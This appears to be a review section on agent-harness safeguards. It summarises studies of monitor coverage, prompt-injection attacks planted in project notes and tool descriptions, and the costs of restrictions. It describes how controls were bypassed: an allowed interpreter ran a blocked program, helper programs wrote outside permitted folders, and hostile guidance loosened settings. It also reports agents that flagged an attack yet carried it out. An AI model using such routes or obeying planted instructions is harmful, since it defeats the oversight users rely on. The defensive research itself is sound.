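Even counting the paths is difficult. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an experimental operating system for agents, first reported that all 123 paths from an agent to the system passed through a gate. A rebuilt test found 59 paths, and only 43 of them passed through a gate. The paper has withdrawn its original claim and now claims complete mediation only for particular kinds of path.

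*Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) maps the tools, subprocesses and file stores an agent can reach, then looks for ways to bypass authorization for effects that should require it. Its tests found 11 bypasses, and its guarantee excludes the parts of the system where they occurred. Such a narrow guarantee is more useful than a broad, untested one, as long as users know what it excludes.

Mathematical proof does not remove the need for these tests. In *Agenra* (2026), a computer-checked proof covers the core of a monitor that authorizes tool calls. The proof assumes that the ordinary Python code passing calls to that core works correctly, and the monitor provides no protection for calls that never reach it.

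Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) come closest to a full coverage test with the tool in *guardscope*. They list 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect, and predict from a safety product's source code which of those paths the product can check. They test the prediction by replaying 15 fixed actions through a harness, without a model, while a kernel sensor records what happens. Before each run, the tool attempts an action that the policy must deny, and continues only if the product refuses it. Without this step, a product that was still starting up might appear to have been bypassed.

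Coverage varied with placement. A gateway between the harness and its remote tool servers checked only the calls sent over that connection. The permission system of the harness Pi checked all seven tool calls in the test but none of the other eight actions, such as direct network connections and file writes. Using a gateway alongside the permission system still left all eight unchecked.

By contrast, ActPlane, a monitor in the kernel, checked none of the tool calls but seven of the eight actions that weren't tool calls. It missed the eighth, a network message, because it had no hook for that type. A kernel monitor's position should let it cover 13 of the 15 paths, but it still needs a hook for each kind of action.

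Together, Pi's permission system and ActPlane would have checked 14 of the 15 actions. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of control, though they tested them separately. The replayed actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the predictions remain untested. An action counts as checked even if the product makes a bad decision about it.

### Turning one safeguard on and off

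Coverage tests show which actions reach a check, but not how much harm the check prevents. To measure that, researchers attack an agent with a safeguard on and again with it off. Zhu and colleagues did this with six of the harnesses they had surveyed: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot.

The agents worked on 23 coding tasks, with hostile material planted where they would find it, for example in project notes, tool descriptions or records from outside services. All the agents used one model, GLM-5.2, across 2,500 trials. Programs outside each agent's environment checked the files, databases and messages afterwards, so the results do not depend on what the agent reported.

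The percentages in the table are based on individual checks. Attack success is the share of planned harmful effects that occurred, and task success is the share of tested requirements that the agent met.

| Setting turned on | Harnesses compared | Attack success, off → on | Task success, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 6 | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
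| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 6 | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 4 | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Limits on MCP tools | 6 | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Limits on file locations | 4 | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 5 | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Prompt-injection filter | 1 | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

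Each setting had its own tasks and attacks, so the table can't be used to rank the safeguards. For instance, a list of forbidden commands only had to block the commands that its tasks gave the agent a reason to use.

Automatic approval is the only setting in the table that removes a safeguard. With it off, a second model answered the permission requests in place of a person. The effect of this review varied widely between harnesses. In Codex, 81.7% of the harmful effects still occurred with review, while in Qwen Code none did. In Gemini CLI, review reduced attack success from 100% to 3.3% and lowered task success by only 2.3 percentage points. Most of the overall gain in task success from automatic approval came from gptme, Qwen Code and Copilot.

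#### What the restrictions cost

Network isolation reduced task success by 24.5 percentage points, and read-only mode reduced it by 34.0. Almost all of this loss came from requirements that the restrictions made impossible to meet. With the network off, agents met 162 fewer requirements, 161 of which needed a network connection. Their local code worked about as well as before. In read-only mode, agents met 367 fewer requirements, 347 of which needed a lasting change.

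How much read-only mode limits an agent therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks. It would barely affect an agent that only has to explain some code, but it would prevent one that has to repair the code from finishing.

In one task, an agent had to install a package from the internet, and the installation also sent data to an attacker. Network isolation in Claude Code reduced attack success on this task from 100% to zero, but it also blocked the download, and task success fell from 96% to 76%. A rule that allowed connections only to the package site might have permitted the download and still stopped the data from reaching the attacker.

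Treating a project as untrusted prevented Gemini CLI from starting, which accounts for the whole loss of task success. The other four harnesses ignored some of the project's settings but still met every requirement, and attack success fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

Some restrictions improved the agents' work. When a list of forbidden commands stopped agents from copying a signing key into their reports, more of the reports met the user's requirements.

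#### Reaching a blocked action by another route

Half of the harmful effects still occurred when lists of allowed commands were in use. In one trial, hostile project notes described an unauthorized program as a necessary validation step. Qwen Code's list blocked the program but allowed an interpreter, which can run other programs, and the agent then used the interpreter to run the blocked program. The trial met all six requirements and produced all three harmful effects. In another trial, the agent completed the same task without the unauthorized program, so the task did not require it.

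The list controlled which commands the agent could name, but those commands could still start other programs. To close the gap, a check has to run whenever a program starts, or the harness has to run permitted interpreters in a sandbox that limits the damage they can do. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, found similar weaknesses in a proprietary coding assistant that relied on command lists and user approval.

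Limits on file locations reduced attack success to zero in Codex and gptme but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code. The attacks used helper programs to change files outside the permitted folders. A limit that applied only to a harness's own file-editing tool would not stop those programs, which may explain the difference.

### The same model in another harness

A model's safety can vary greatly with its harness. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 combinations of six models and three harnesses on 128 cases. In each case, the user had a harmless goal, but an attacker hid instructions in material the agent needed to read. With GLM-5.2, attacks succeeded in 54.7% of runs in OpenClaw, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot.

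Which model was safest also depended on the harness. GLM-5.2 had the lowest attack success in Nanobot, while MiniMax M3 had the lowest in the other two harnesses. A developer therefore can't assume that the safest model in one harness will be the safest in another.

Bai and colleagues divided the cases into six phases of an agent's work. Attacks succeeded most often during configuration in all three harnesses. In the configuration cases, the user asks the agent to set up something like a connection or a security policy, and hostile setup guidance leads it to choose an unsafe setting. The task itself requires changing settings, so a rule that permits the task may also permit the attack.

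This result concerns configuration changes the model makes. It is evidence about tamper resistance, not startup order, because it doesn't measure what a harness does with a project's settings before calling the model. It supports requiring separate approval for changes that loosen permissions, even when the user has asked for help with configuration.

Many agents recognised an attack and still carried it out. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 identified a security risk in 92.2% of runs, yet attacks succeeded in 54.7%. These rates add up to 146.9%, so at least 46.9% of runs included both a warning and a successful attack. The benchmark counts a warning at any point in the run, so some may have come after the harm. A harness that held the next action after a warning could prevent some of these attacks, but only if the warning came before the harm.

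Another model, GPT-5.4, judged the outcomes. Its verdicts matched automatic checks on attack success in 89.7% of 360 sampled runs. An error rate of about 10% could change some of the close rankings, but it is unlikely to explain the whole 42-percentage-point gap for GLM-5.2.

### Would a pause make the model more careful?

In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) studied how a harness affects a model's caution. They asked agents to set up projects whose instructions led to unsafe software packages, such as packages from an untrusted server. An agent passed only if it avoided the package or warned the user before installing it. A later warning counted as a failure because a package can run code during installation.

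They then gave the same model the same project in two harnesses:

| Model and source of the package | Caught in Claude Code | Caught in Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, server on the user's own machine | 10 of 10 | 9 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, server on the internet | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Both differences are too large to plausibly be due to chance. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the result for Opus to Claude Code's approval step, which they say gives the model time, before a command runs, to act on anything it has identified as suspicious. They attribute the result for Sonnet to the security guidance in Copilot's system prompt, which led the model to treat an unfamiliar internet address as suspicious.

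The experiment shows that the harness matters, but it is less certain that the pause explains why. An approval step delays the command after the model has written it, so it does not obviously give the model more time to think. When Opus refused, it had already downloaded the package without installing it and read the code inside. The harnesses also have different prompts, so the pause was not the only difference between them. To isolate the effect of the pause, researchers would have to turn the approval step on and off within one harness.

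Other results from the study provide better evidence about timing. When a project specified package versions with known vulnerabilities, agents installed them in all 270 runs. In 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot, Opus named the vulnerability, but only after installing the package.

The installation tool can also warn too late. npm, which installs JavaScript packages, automatically reports known vulnerabilities once the packages are on the disk. In a test with 20 vulnerable packages, Opus relayed the warning every time, while GPT-5.5 did so once. If npm reported the vulnerabilities before installing anything, a harness could use the report to stop the installation.

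Prompting helped only when it named the right danger. General advice to examine package names and sources did not stop agents from installing a vulnerable version. When Bagmar and Saraf told Sonnet to check versions against known vulnerabilities, it refused one such package in 10 of 10 runs, up from 2 of 10 without the instruction. They also built an automatic check of names, sources and versions that runs before installation, whether or not the model has become suspicious, and report that it closes most of the gap.

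### What attack success rates leave out

Low attack success in one of these studies is weak evidence about attacks the study did not include. Zhu and colleagues used one model, Bai and colleagues used six, and Bagmar and Saraf used seven. All three used attacks prepared in advance, but a determined attacker could study a particular safeguard and look for a way around it.

Even for the attacks tested, a zero can be less reassuring than it looks. With network isolation on, Codex produced no harmful effects in 20 trials. If the true chance of harm in each trial were 14%, the chance of 20 harmless trials in a row would still be about 5%:

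(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

The result is therefore not enough to confidently rule out a rate somewhat below 14%, even on the same two tasks. More trials would narrow this range, but they would not reveal a path that none of the attacks used. An attacker who knows of an unchecked path can use it every time, however well the check performs elsewhere.

A check that blocks almost everything can also produce low attack success. Measuring task success reveals some of this overblocking. Pairing each harmful input with a harmless counterpart, as Qin and colleagues did with archives, tests more directly whether the check can tell them apart.

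None of the three attack studies moved an otherwise identical check to a different position. The comparisons between harnesses changed prompts, tools and permissions together, and the on-and-off tests measured whether a safeguard helped, not whether it would have helped more elsewhere. Qin and colleagues' archive tests provide the clearest evidence on placement. The same extractor kept agents within the size limit only when it replaced the usual program. Even then, some agents tried a second, unguarded extraction program and stayed within the limit by luck. An attack test alone would have given a perfect score despite the unguarded program, which a coverage test would have found.
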